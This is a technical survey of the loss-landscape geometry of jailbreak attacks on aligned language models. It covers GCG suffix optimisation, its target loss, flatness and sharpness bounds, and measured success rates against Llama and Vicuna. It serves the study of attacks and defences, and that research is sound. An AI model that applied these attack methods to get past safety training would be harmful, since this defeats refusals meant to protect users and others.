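# Loss-landscape geometry of adversarial attacks on aligned language models

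## The attack loss and what flat and sharp mean

Companies that release language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this safety training, and they call the resulting model aligned, in a narrow sense of the word. An adversarial attack is a search for an input that gets past the refusal. Much of the research since 2023 treats this search as numerical optimisation. The attacker picks a number, called the loss, that falls as a forbidden answer becomes more likely, and changes the input until the loss is low. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of whatever the attacker or researcher varies, much as height is a function of position on a map. Its shape around a successful attack bears on whether small changes would break the attack and how much of the space of possible inputs safety training has covered.

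### From text to a loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called its embedding. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal likely after a harmful request, and those of a compliant answer unlikely.

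A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In the form most relevant here, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends a short string, called the suffix, which often looks like gibberish. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has over 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. Nobody can try them all, so the attacker needs a quantity that shows whether a change to the suffix is an improvement.

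Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, supplied the one that most later work uses. They chose a compliant opening, of the form "Sure, here is" followed by the request restated, and searched for the suffix that made this opening most probable. (Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, swaps one suffix token at a time.) If a₁, a₂, … aₙ are the tokens of the opening, the target loss is

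L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | prompt, suffix, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Each term is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost the same objective.

Some papers sum the loss over tokens and others average it, so converting a loss back to a probability requires knowing which was done. A mean loss of 1 nat per token corresponds to a typical token probability of e⁻¹, about 0.37, so a ten-token opening has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. At a mean loss of 0.1 nats, the typical token probability is about 0.90 and the probability of the whole opening is about 0.37. Loss values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention and target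 length.

Whether an attacker can compute this loss depends on their access to the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read the responses. Computing gradients of the target loss requires white-box access, as do the curvature measurements that much of this subject relies on, so the evidence comes overwhelmingly from models with openly available weights.

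### Why a low loss is only a stand-in

The attacker wants a harmful answer, but the target loss depends only on the probability of its first few words. Zou and colleagues chose a short target because a request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one from the one the attacker wrote. A fully written answer also fits only one request. They assumed that a model that has begun to comply will generally continue, but this assumption can fail. If the target is just the word "Sure", a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke will lower the loss without producing anything harmful, so their target also restates the request.

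Du and colleagues write down the real objective next to the stand-in. What the attacker is after is the probability that a response drawn from the model counts as a jailbreak. The target loss is what they call a surrogate for it. Deciding what counts requires a judge, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, treat as a function that returns 1 for an objectionable response and 0 otherwise; in practice it may be a search for set phrases, a second language model, a trained classifier or a person. From the judge follows the usual score, the attack success rate (ASR). For n harmful requests, each with its suffix,

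ASR = (1/n) × (number of responses that the judge marks 1)

Xu and colleagues object that this one number doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run or carries over to other models. More basically, an optimiser has no slope to follow when the verdict jumps between 0 and 1, so attackers minimise the loss instead and hope that the verdict changes too.

The target loss does not always track whether an attack succeeds. On Vicuna, an open chat model, Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours, but only 88 of 100 when the output had to match a set string exactly, so a model can do harm without reproducing the attacker's wording. The opposite failure, in which the loss falls but the attack does not succeed more often, seems more troubling for the study of landscapes. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked GCG and a later variant over 500 steps on Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's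 open models. The loss kept falling to the end, while the success rate had largely levelled off by about step 350. Xiao's target was only two tokens long, so the loss covered very little of the answer, and a longer target might well track the outcome better. Still, a low point in the target loss shows only that the model is likely to start its answer in a certain way, and whether harm follows has to be checked separately.

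### Slope and curvature on a single curve

Suppose the target opening is a single token and the model's output depends on one number z, the log-odds of that token against all others. The token's probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the loss is −log p. The gradient, which for one variable is the slope, is −(1 − p). The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is p(1 − p).

| Model's state | z | p | Loss | Slope | Second derivative | Change in loss if z rises by 1 |
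|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident refusal | −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | −0.99 | 0.007 | −0.99 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.38 |
| Confident compliance | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 | −0.004 |

Curvature is highest where the model is undecided and equally small at both extremes. The loss stays nearly constant only in the bottom row. In the top row it falls along a steep, almost straight line, which would also count as flat under a measure based only on second derivatives. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) note in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that some studies measure flatness by randomly perturbing a model's weights and observing the loss, while others compute second derivatives. These methods can disagree away from a minimum, where the slope is not zero.

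With many variables, the gradient g is the list of slopes, one for each variable, and the Hessian H is the square table of all second derivatives. The trace of the Hessian, tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal. For a small step d,

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

If d points in a random direction and has length r in a space of N dimensions, the slope term averages to zero and the curvature term averages r² tr(H)/(2N). The trace thus measures average curvature. It can be small even when the loss curves steeply along a few directions, and an attacker, unlike random noise, can choose the direction.

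Raw curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. If a network's output depends on the product of a weight w and a feature h, multiplying h by ten and dividing w by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the second derivative with respect to w a hundred times larger. Walter and colleagues therefore use relative sharpness, which multiplies the trace by the squared size of the weights so that this rescaling has no effect.

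### What varies, how far, and which loss

The curve above had one variable. In a language model, we can vary at least three kinds of things, and the same attack can look different depending on which we vary.

The smallest possible step in token space is swapping one token, or one character in raw text, so there are no true derivatives. Sharpness here describes how often the attack still works after a given number of edits.

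Embedding space is continuous, so a researcher can move a token's vector by any amount and compute gradients and Hessians. But nearly all points in this space correspond to no text, so smoothness there is a limited guide to how the loss behaves on text. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) expresses the effect of swapping a token as the gradient times the jump between the old and new embeddings, plus an error term that depends on the length of the jump. Real tokens lie far enough apart for the error to matter. Among the swaps shortlisted using the gradient, the agreement between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

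In weight space, the input stays fixed and the model's parameters vary. This is the oldest usage. In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used "flat" to describe a large region of weight settings that all give similarly small error, and *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) starts from their definition. Someone who attacks through the prompt never changes the weights, so connecting this kind of flatness to attacks requires an argument. One can still compute the curvature with respect to the weights on a fixed attacked prompt.

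Distance matters as much as the choice of space. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts attacks, which may search the whole input landscape for a failure, with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), which tends to move the weights only a little. A modest flat neighbourhood may therefore contain everywhere that fine-tuning is likely to go but hardly hinder an attacker.

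Studies also differ in which loss they measure. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter and colleagues plotted the loss on the true label for image classifiers, which rises as the attack succeeds. For language models, they plotted the loss on the attacker's target reply, which falls as the attack succeeds. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, varied the weights but measured what they call the robust loss, the loss on inputs that an attack has already altered. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2023) stays in input space, moving finished adversarial images along 20 random directions and averaging the change in a similarity score. All of these papers describe their findings in terms of flatness.

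Calling an attack "sharp" is meaningful only if one specifies what varies, by how much, and which loss is used. The answers can differ widely, as they do for GCG on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues changed a small share of the characters in GCG suffixes and saw the success rate collapse, which makes the attack sharp in text. Walter and colleagues followed GCG prompts on the same family of models and found that relative sharpness, which is measured in weight space, rose at first and then slowly declined. These results are compatible because they measure sharpness with respect to different variables.

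### Narrow pockets or broad regions

The disagreement over what to expect began with image classifiers, before aligned language models existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture made networks misclassify it, and described such inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

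That is good evidence that attacks are hard to find by accident, but weaker evidence that an attack, once found, is fragile. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that attacks are not fragile. If each of N inputs to a linear model changes by a small amount ε, with every sign chosen to match the corresponding weight, the output shifts by εmN, where m is the average size of a weight. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and if the weights are of similar size the shift is only about εm√N. For a digit image of 784 pixels, matching the signs therefore shifts the output about 28 times as far. Any step with a large enough component in the direction given by the matched signs will work. When they traced a path along that direction, they found misclassifications over a continuous stretch of it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial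 Examples* (2017) extended this finding from one line to many orthogonal directions, which together span a contiguous region of misclassified points.

Walter and colleagues applied the broad-region view to weight-space curvature. In their image experiments, attacks that ran long enough passed through a sharp region and ended in a flat one where the model was confidently wrong. They called this flat region the uncanny valley. Their attacks on language models rarely reached it, which they attributed to the discreteness of text and the weakness of available attacks. In 2024, they hypothesized that stronger attacks would reach it.

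Robey and colleagues, by contrast, found that attack suffixes were fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of edit. If attacks on language models generally sit in such narrow regions of the loss landscape, a defender can break most of them by slightly scrambling several copies of the input and taking a vote over the results. But the fragile suffixes may just be the ones where a weak search happens to stop. In that case, an attacker who searches longer, or who optimises for survival under edits, should find suffixes that still work after scrambling.

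## Theory: what flatness can guarantee about robustness

The link between flatness in weight space and robustness to input attacks is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output depends only on the product of weights and input. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, raising either by 10% raises the product from 6 to 6.6. So if the loss barely changes when the weight changes by 10%, it also barely changes when the input changes by 10%.

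Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, applied this reasoning to one layer inside a deep network. They split the network in two. A feature extractor φ turns the input x into a list of m numbers, its features, and a weight matrix w turns the features into one score for each possible output. For any m × m matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

Changing the features φ by Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights w by wA, because w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. Unless the features are all zero, a suitable A can produce any change in them, so every attack that acts through the features has an equivalent change of weights. If the loss is flat under all weight changes of that size, the attack fails.

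This reasoning assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the features change. In synthetic tests by Petzka and colleagues, flatness stopped correlating with generalisation (how well performance on training data carries over to new data) once nearby points had different labels. Suffix attacks seem to satisfy the assumption, since a harmful request followed by gibberish is still harmful. Edits to the request itself may violate the assumption, because changing one word can make the request harmless.

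### A formula for relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues derived an exact formula for curvature at the penultimate layer, where w acts on the network's final features. In a language model, w has one row for each of the k tokens in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(wⱼ·φ) / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·φ)

Suppose the loss is the negative log-probability of some token we regard as correct. Its gradient with respect to row wⱼ is (pⱼ − yⱼ)φ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The label enters only as a constant, so it disappears when we differentiate again. The second derivatives are pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)φφᵀ within row j and −pⱼpₗφφᵀ between rows j and l. Only the first kind contributes to the trace, and multiplying the trace by the squared size of the weights gives relative sharpness:

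κ = ‖w‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

Here ‖w‖² and ‖φ‖² are the sums of the squared entries of w and of the features φ. The middle factor depends only on how confident the model is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, (k − 1)/k, when all tokens are equally likely. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives the same confidence term for the convolutional layers of image networks.

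Computing κ with the formula takes only a few sums, whereas the full Hessian of w would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ entries with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features. But the formula does not include the true label, so a model that is confidently wrong gets the same low κ as one that is confidently right, if their features are of similar size.

This is a simplified measure. The fuller version that Petzka and colleagues defined in 2020 weights each block of the Hessian by the overlap between the corresponding rows of w. For a softmax output it reduces to

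‖φ‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ‖wⱼ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

This is the spread among the rows for tokens with non-negligible probability. The simplified κ includes the size of every row, even for tokens with almost no chance of appearing, so with a large vocabulary it can be thousands of times larger. Both versions go to zero as the probability of one token approaches 1.

### Refuse or comply

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer.

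| State | p(refuse) | p(comply) | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| Partway | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the attack | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |

If the features keep roughly the same length, relative sharpness must rise about 25-fold and then fall back to where it started. This follows from the formula, whatever the model has learned about safety. A larger vocabulary doesn't remove the peak. If the probability of refusing falls continuously from 0.99 to 0.01, it must pass through 0.5, where the confidence term is at least 0.5 however the rest of the probability is divided.

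Measurements along a real attack can still miss some or all of the sharpness peak. A search that swaps whole tokens may jump from refusal to compliance in a single step, and an attack that stops as soon as the model begins to comply may end near the top. When sharpness does rise and then fall during an attack, this mostly reflects the model's switch from refusing to complying.

### The bound on how much the loss can rise

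Walter and colleagues turned the equivalence between feature changes and weight changes into a bound. For a clean input x, a perturbed input ξ and a fixed correct label,

loss(ξ) − loss(x) ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Largest allowed distance between x and ξ |
| L | Lipschitz constant of φ: the features move at most L times as far as the input |
| r | Lower limit on the length of the feature vector φ(x) |
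| κ | Relative sharpness at the clean input |
| k, m | Number of possible outputs and number of features |

The bound also assumes that inputs have length at most 1, that the loss is cross-entropy (the negative log-probability used above) and that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. For a jailbreak, x would be the embeddings of a harmful request and the label would be the start of a refusal, so the bound would limit how unlikely the refusal can become.

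By the Lipschitz assumption, moving the input by δ moves the features by at most Lδ, which is at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of their length. By the identity above, this is the same as changing the weights by ΔwA, where A is a rotation or reflection. Expanding the loss in powers of Δ gives a slope term, a curvature term of at most ½Δ²κ, and a remainder, which Walter and colleagues bound by Δ³kmL³/24. The slope term vanishes at a minimum. Substituting Lδ/r for Δ gives the result.

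The assumption about the minimum is strong because a softmax model with finite weights never has exactly zero slope on a single example. In the two-token model at 0.99 confidence, with the smallest weights that can produce that confidence, the assumption removes a slope term whose upper bound is larger than the curvature term's until the features have moved by about 44% of their length.

Petzka and colleagues had proved an average-case counterpart. If A is a random rotation or reflection, the leading term in the expected increase is Δ²κ/(2m), which is m times smaller than the worst-case term. A model with 4,096 features could therefore be very stable under random changes to those features and still be vulnerable to changes chosen by an attacker.

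### The bound at the size of a language model

Llama-2-7B, an open chat model, has k = 32,000 and m = 4,096. Suppose, generously, that κ = 0 and L = r = 1, and that we tolerate a rise in the loss of 1 nat. Then

δ = (24 / (32,000 × 4,096))^(1/3) ≈ 0.0057

The guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.6% of the maximum input length. For an image network with 10 classes and 512 features, the same calculation gives 0.17. Even a 1-nat increase in loss is large, since it lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.36. The radius also shrinks with the square of L, so doubling how strongly the features respond to the input reduces the radius to a quarter.

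Making the loss flatter cannot help here, because κ is already zero. In the 2024 version of their work, Walter and colleagues gave an informal formula in which the radius grows without limit as κ shrinks, but in 2025 they added that the radius levels off. They also noted in 2024 that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

However, much of this weakness comes from the proof. Cross-entropy cannot rise by more than the largest change in the difference between two scores, so if D is the largest distance between any two rows of w, the loss rises by at most DLδ. With D = 20 and L = 1, this bound doesn't use curvature, yet it guarantees a radius of 0.05 for the same 1-nat rise in loss, which is almost nine times larger.

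The cubic term also seems to contain an error, because it does not depend on the size of w even though the weight change ΔwA does. One counterexample is a model with one feature, equal to the input, and two outputs with weights 10 and −10. At x = 1 the model gives the first output a probability of almost 1, and κ is below one millionth. Moving the input to −0.5 raises the loss by about 10, but the bound allows an increase of only about 0.28. Multiplying the cubic term by ‖w‖³ would fix this case and make the guaranteed radius even smaller for models with large weights.

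Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee. We think the qualitative point holds despite these problems: low curvature limits how fast the loss can rise near the point where one measures the curvature, and the limit weakens quickly with distance.

### Rescaling the last weights

Walter and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s after training, with s set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5, 10 and 50. This scales all the class scores by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence, and with it the curvature, but not the class it predicts.

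They then followed the loss along attacks made with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image by a small step that raises the loss and limits how far the result can be from the original. The main results are for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attack was deliberately weak, with 25 steps of 0.001 each, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the attacked images correctly.

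With s = 0.5, the loss in the example climbed from the first step. With s = 50, it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. The stable stretch was wider when relative sharpness at the clean image was lower. Three other architectures showed the same pattern, though the link between sharpness and width was weaker on CIFAR-100.

A two-class model shows why. Let z be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, before rescaling by s. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻ˢᶻ).

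| z | Loss, s = 0.5 | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 10 | Loss, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.00005 | < 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.007 | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 5.0 | 25 |

The prediction flips at z = 0 whatever the value of s. Rescaling flattens the loss on the correct side of this boundary and steepens it on the wrong side, but the boundary doesn't move. (Walter and colleagues treat smaller s as sharper throughout. That is true of the trace, but κ also contains ‖w‖², which shrinks with s. In the two-class model κ peaks when the preferred class has a probability of about 0.92.)

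A second test shows that this kind of flatness can be misleading. Under a stronger PGD attack, accuracy was 0% for the original ResNet-18 and 93% with s = 100, the same as on clean images. But the rescaled networks still misclassified every adversarial image made on the original network, because rescaling had only made the gradients useless for finding the vulnerabilities.

Walter and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, made the stable regions of a ResNet-18 about 20 times wider. The more robust network was, if anything, slightly sharper, with a Hessian trace of 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. The researchers attribute this difference in curvature to lower confidence. In the version published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, they conclude that robustness beyond a local neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply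 away from the data.

### The reparameterisation objection

Raw curvature depends on the scale of the weights, which is the basis of a well-known objection to flatness measures. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output of such a network unchanged. However, second derivatives within the first of these layers shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second grow by the same factor. Any minimum with some curvature therefore has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp.

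Stutz and colleagues found in practice that scaling a network's weights changed its measured curvature but not its robustness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the steepest-curving direction, was 1,990 for their baseline network, 505 with the weights scaled up, and 7,936 with them scaled down.

Dinh and colleagues extended the objection to inputs, since rescaling or otherwise preprocessing the input changes the gradients even when the underlying function is the same. This matters for attacks on embeddings. If two models differ only in that one stores its embeddings at twice the scale and its next layer compensates, they produce the same text, but their slopes in embedding space differ by a factor of two.

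Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the factor ‖w‖² to make the measure invariant to such rescaling. The simplified κ is invariant only to rescaling whole layers. Walter and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a footnote that rescaling individual neurons can still change it. For example, if two features and their two weights all equal 1, then ‖w‖²‖φ‖² = 4. Multiplying one feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the output unchanged but raises the product to about 102.

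Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replied that gradients also depend on the parameterisation, yet people train networks with them because the parameterisation stays fixed in practice. This reply is fair for our purposes because w doesn't change during an attack on a single model, so the attacker's progress can't be an artefact of rescaling. Rescaling is a much greater risk when comparing the sharpness of two models.

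Granziol's own objection is harder to answer. As a model trained with cross-entropy becomes more confident, its second derivatives shrink exponentially, while the weights that multiply them enter only as powers. The exponential shrinkage dominates, so large weights and low loss make a model look flat. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it should make models sharper. In a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, increasing weight decay raised accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest eigenvalue from 12.26 to 15.84. Walter and colleagues proved that scaling up the last weights of a correct classifier also lowers a broad class of sharpness measures, including κ. In the two-token model, if the scores differ by 2, multiplying the weights by five cuts κ by a factor of about 90.

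The older claim that flat models generalise better is still disputed. Petzka and colleagues trained a small image network to 110 minima and found that relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the other measures they tried. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested larger and more varied models, including a fine-tuned language model, using sharpness measures designed to withstand rescaling. Sharpness generally correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and in several cases sharper models did better on unfamiliar data. *Flatness After All?* (2025) still uses flatness but measures it with a summary of the Hessian other than the trace.

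### Why the last-layer argument fails for transformers

Walter and colleagues justify measuring only the last layer with an argument about ReLU networks. The layers of these networks are piecewise linear, so they can pass curvature back from the output but add none. If the output has zero curvature, every earlier layer does too. They note in a footnote that the argument does not hold for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, because attention can introduce curvature. Attention mixes information between tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens, so its output is not linear in its input.

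The formula for κ still holds in a transformer, since it needs only a softmax output, but the argument that extends it from the last layer to the rest of the model fails. When a layer is curved, the Hessian for earlier layers gains an extra term, the slope of the loss multiplied by the curvature of the layer. After a successful jailbreak, the slope of the attacker's target loss is close to zero, so this term is small. For the loss on the refusal, the slope is close to its maximum, so the term could be large. The label therefore affects the curvature in earlier layers, even though it dropped out of the last-layer formula. A jailbreak can have almost no relative sharpness while the loss on the refusal curves strongly in earlier layers or in embedding space.

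### Flat weights and robust image models

The evidence linking flatness to robustness is stronger with a different measure of flatness, which Stutz and colleagues used to compare many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to each layer's weights, with a norm up to half that of the weights, attacked the images again after each change, and recorded how much the loss on the attacked images rose. Because the noise scales with the weights, the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described does not affect this measure.

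Across models, this average rise correlated with the loss on attacked test images at 0.85. The rise averaged 0.40 for the most robust group, which misclassified 54.3% of attacked images, and 1.21 for the least robust group, which misclassified 61.0%. When Stutz and colleagues chose the weight changes adversarially, the correlation fell to 0.54. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

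These results don't contradict those of Walter and colleagues. Stutz and colleagues measured whether a model's robustness survives damage to its weights, while κ measures curvature at one input, regardless of whether the model is right. Stutz and colleagues also warn against expecting flatness of the loss on clean images to track robustness.

Confidence also plays a part here. The less robust networks often had a loss above 2.3 on attacked images, which is worse than guessing evenly among ten classes, because they were confidently wrong. Lowering the loss from that level mostly made the networks less sure of their mistakes and prevented few of them. Techniques such as weight decay and data augmentation improved both flatness and robustness, which may also explain the correlation. These results therefore don't show that flattening a language model's loss would make its refusals harder to break,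 particularly if the flattening came from making the model more confident.

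## Experiments on discrete token search

The image attacks above can follow the gradient of the loss step by step, but token searches can only use it to guess which token swaps are worth trying. Most of the evidence on the loss in token space comes from how accurate these guesses are and where the searches end up.

### One step of GCG

A model finds a token's embedding by looking up a row in a table E. A lookup has no derivative. But as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, it gives the same result as multiplying E by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's row and 0 everywhere else, and a multiplication does have a derivative. One backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) therefore gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. If gⱼ is the gradient of the target loss with respect to the embedding at position j, the predicted change in loss from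 swapping the current token c for token v is

gⱼ · (E_v − E_c)

A step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. Compute the predicted change for every swap at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative predictions.
3. Draw B swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting suffix and record its actual target loss.
4. Make the candidate with the lowest actual loss the new suffix.

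The search uses the gradient only to propose token swaps, then chooses between them by their actual loss. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) define the update in *Breadth Beats Depth* so that the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the search can move uphill.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms, and each form has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) uses GCG for a harmless purpose, making models follow a supplied passage. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens per position and tests 512 swaps. The shortlists hold 0.8% of the neighbours (5,120 swaps), and each step tests 0.08% of the neighbours. GCG's success therefore depends heavily on whether the gradient puts good swaps on the shortlists.

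### Why the gradient can mislead

Suppose the suffix has one position, tokens lie along a line, and a token at u has loss (u − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so the linear estimate of the loss at u is 1 − 2u.

| Candidate | Linear estimate | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token at u = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Token at u = 4 | −7 | 9 |

The estimate ranks the token at 4 above the token at 1, although moving to 4 multiplies the loss by nine and moving to 1 reduces it to zero. It also gives a loss of −7 at 4, which is impossible. For a step of size u, the actual change in loss is −2u + u², and the estimate omits u². This matters little for small steps, but when u is greater than 2, u² exceeds 2u and the loss rises. GCG tests the actual loss of the shortlisted tokens, so it can avoid this error only if the better token is on the shortlist.

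*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) proves that GCG's top-ranked token is the best possible swap if the loss is exactly linear. Standard image attacks are optimal under the same assumption, which is reasonable for them because they change each pixel only slightly.

One fix is to penalise long jumps, as Li and colleagues did in Faster-GCG. In the example above, a penalty of u² would restore the exact ranking, but in a real model nobody knows the right penalty in advance. Results have been mixed. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents design attack algorithms, ran 33 existing methods on five open models with the same amount of computation. Faster-GCG ended with a mean loss of about 11, and MAGIC, a variant of GCG that uses the gradients at the current tokens to decide which positions to change, reached 5.18. Both did worse than ordinary GCG, which reached 4.43.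 However, the task was to force strings of random tokens, and *Claudini* warns that a poor ranking on this task does not mean a method is weak at jailbreaking.

### Does the gradient beat guessing?

Wang and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks candidate tokens. For 20 harmful requests and four random suffix positions in each, they tried every token in the vocabulary, ranked the tokens by actual loss, and compared that ranking with the gradient's. The rank-biased overlap was between 0.503 and 0.517 on four open chat models, whereas random orderings scored about 0.50. The same kind of comparison typically gives more than 0.90 for image models. Wang and colleagues concluded that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random choice.

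This measure may understate how useful the gradient is to GCG. Rank-biased overlap is the fraction of entries shared by the top d of two lists, averaged over all depths d. The average can give more weight to the top of the lists, but two random orderings of 32,000 tokens would then score close to zero, so a random score of 0.50 implies nearly equal weights at all depths. With equal weights, two lists that matched perfectly on the best 256 tokens and were random after that would score only about 0.53. GCG needs good swaps to be common in the shortlist, and a score of 0.506 on Llama-2 is compatible with a shortlist much better than chance. The shortlist doesn't have to be in the right order, because GCG tests actual losses. The agreement of 0.044 that Li and colleagues found among shortlisted swaps is therefore weaker evidence against the gradient than it looks.

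Wang and colleagues' attacks suggest that the gradient does help. They used 200 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and compared GCG with an otherwise similar search that picks candidate swaps at random. The table gives success rates in per cent after 500 and 1,000 steps. The last row shows their own method, which also uses random swaps but starts from a better suffix.

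| Search | Llama-3-8B, 500 | Llama-3-8B, 1,000 | Llama-2-7B, 500 | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Random swaps | 33.5 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Random swaps, better start | 46.0 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 99.5 |

After 1,000 steps, GCG's success rate was higher than that of random swaps by 12 percentage points on Llama-3 and 26 on Llama-2. A GCG step takes 85% longer than a random step, so 500 GCG steps take about as long as 925 random ones. At roughly equal time, GCG still did clearly better on Llama-2 (53.5% against at most 37.5%), while the two were about level on Llama-3. On Vicuna and Mistral, two less resistant models, both searches succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 steps, so we can learn little about the gradient's effect from those models.

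*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that estimates the gradient from the model's internal activations, and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. On HarmBench, the exact and estimated gradients gave success rates of 49.4% and 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 17.2% and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B. Random suffixes succeeded on 5.9% and 8.1% of requests on the two models, respectively. Each random suffix was drawn once, without any search, so this comparison shows that searching works better than not searching. Measuring the gradient's contribution would require a version of GCG that draws its candidates at random but still tests them, as Wang and colleagues' random search does.

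The close match between exact and estimated gradients is more informative, because it indicates that GCG tolerates a fair amount of error in its shortlist. Either the useful part of the gradient is simple enough for a linear formula to capture, or GCG's success depends mostly on testing the candidates' actual losses. The estimated gradient also roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second wherever GCG worked.

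The strongest evidence that gradients help comes from *Claudini*. Each method had to make a model produce ten random tokens by optimising a 15-token suffix, within a computation budget that included backward passes. On Llama-2, GCG ended with a mean loss of 4.15, while four methods that never compute a gradient ended between 8.66 and 13.59. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, some of the gradient-free methods did no better than assigning equal probability to each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.4.

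Random strings are a harder target than a compliant opening because an aligned model already gives the compliant opening a non-negligible probability. *Claudini* also removed the hand-written templates and starting suffixes that one of the gradient-free methods relies on in real jailbreaks. Random search can be good enough when many token swaps lower the loss, and the gradient seems to matter more as useful swaps become rarer.

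### Working back through weakened models

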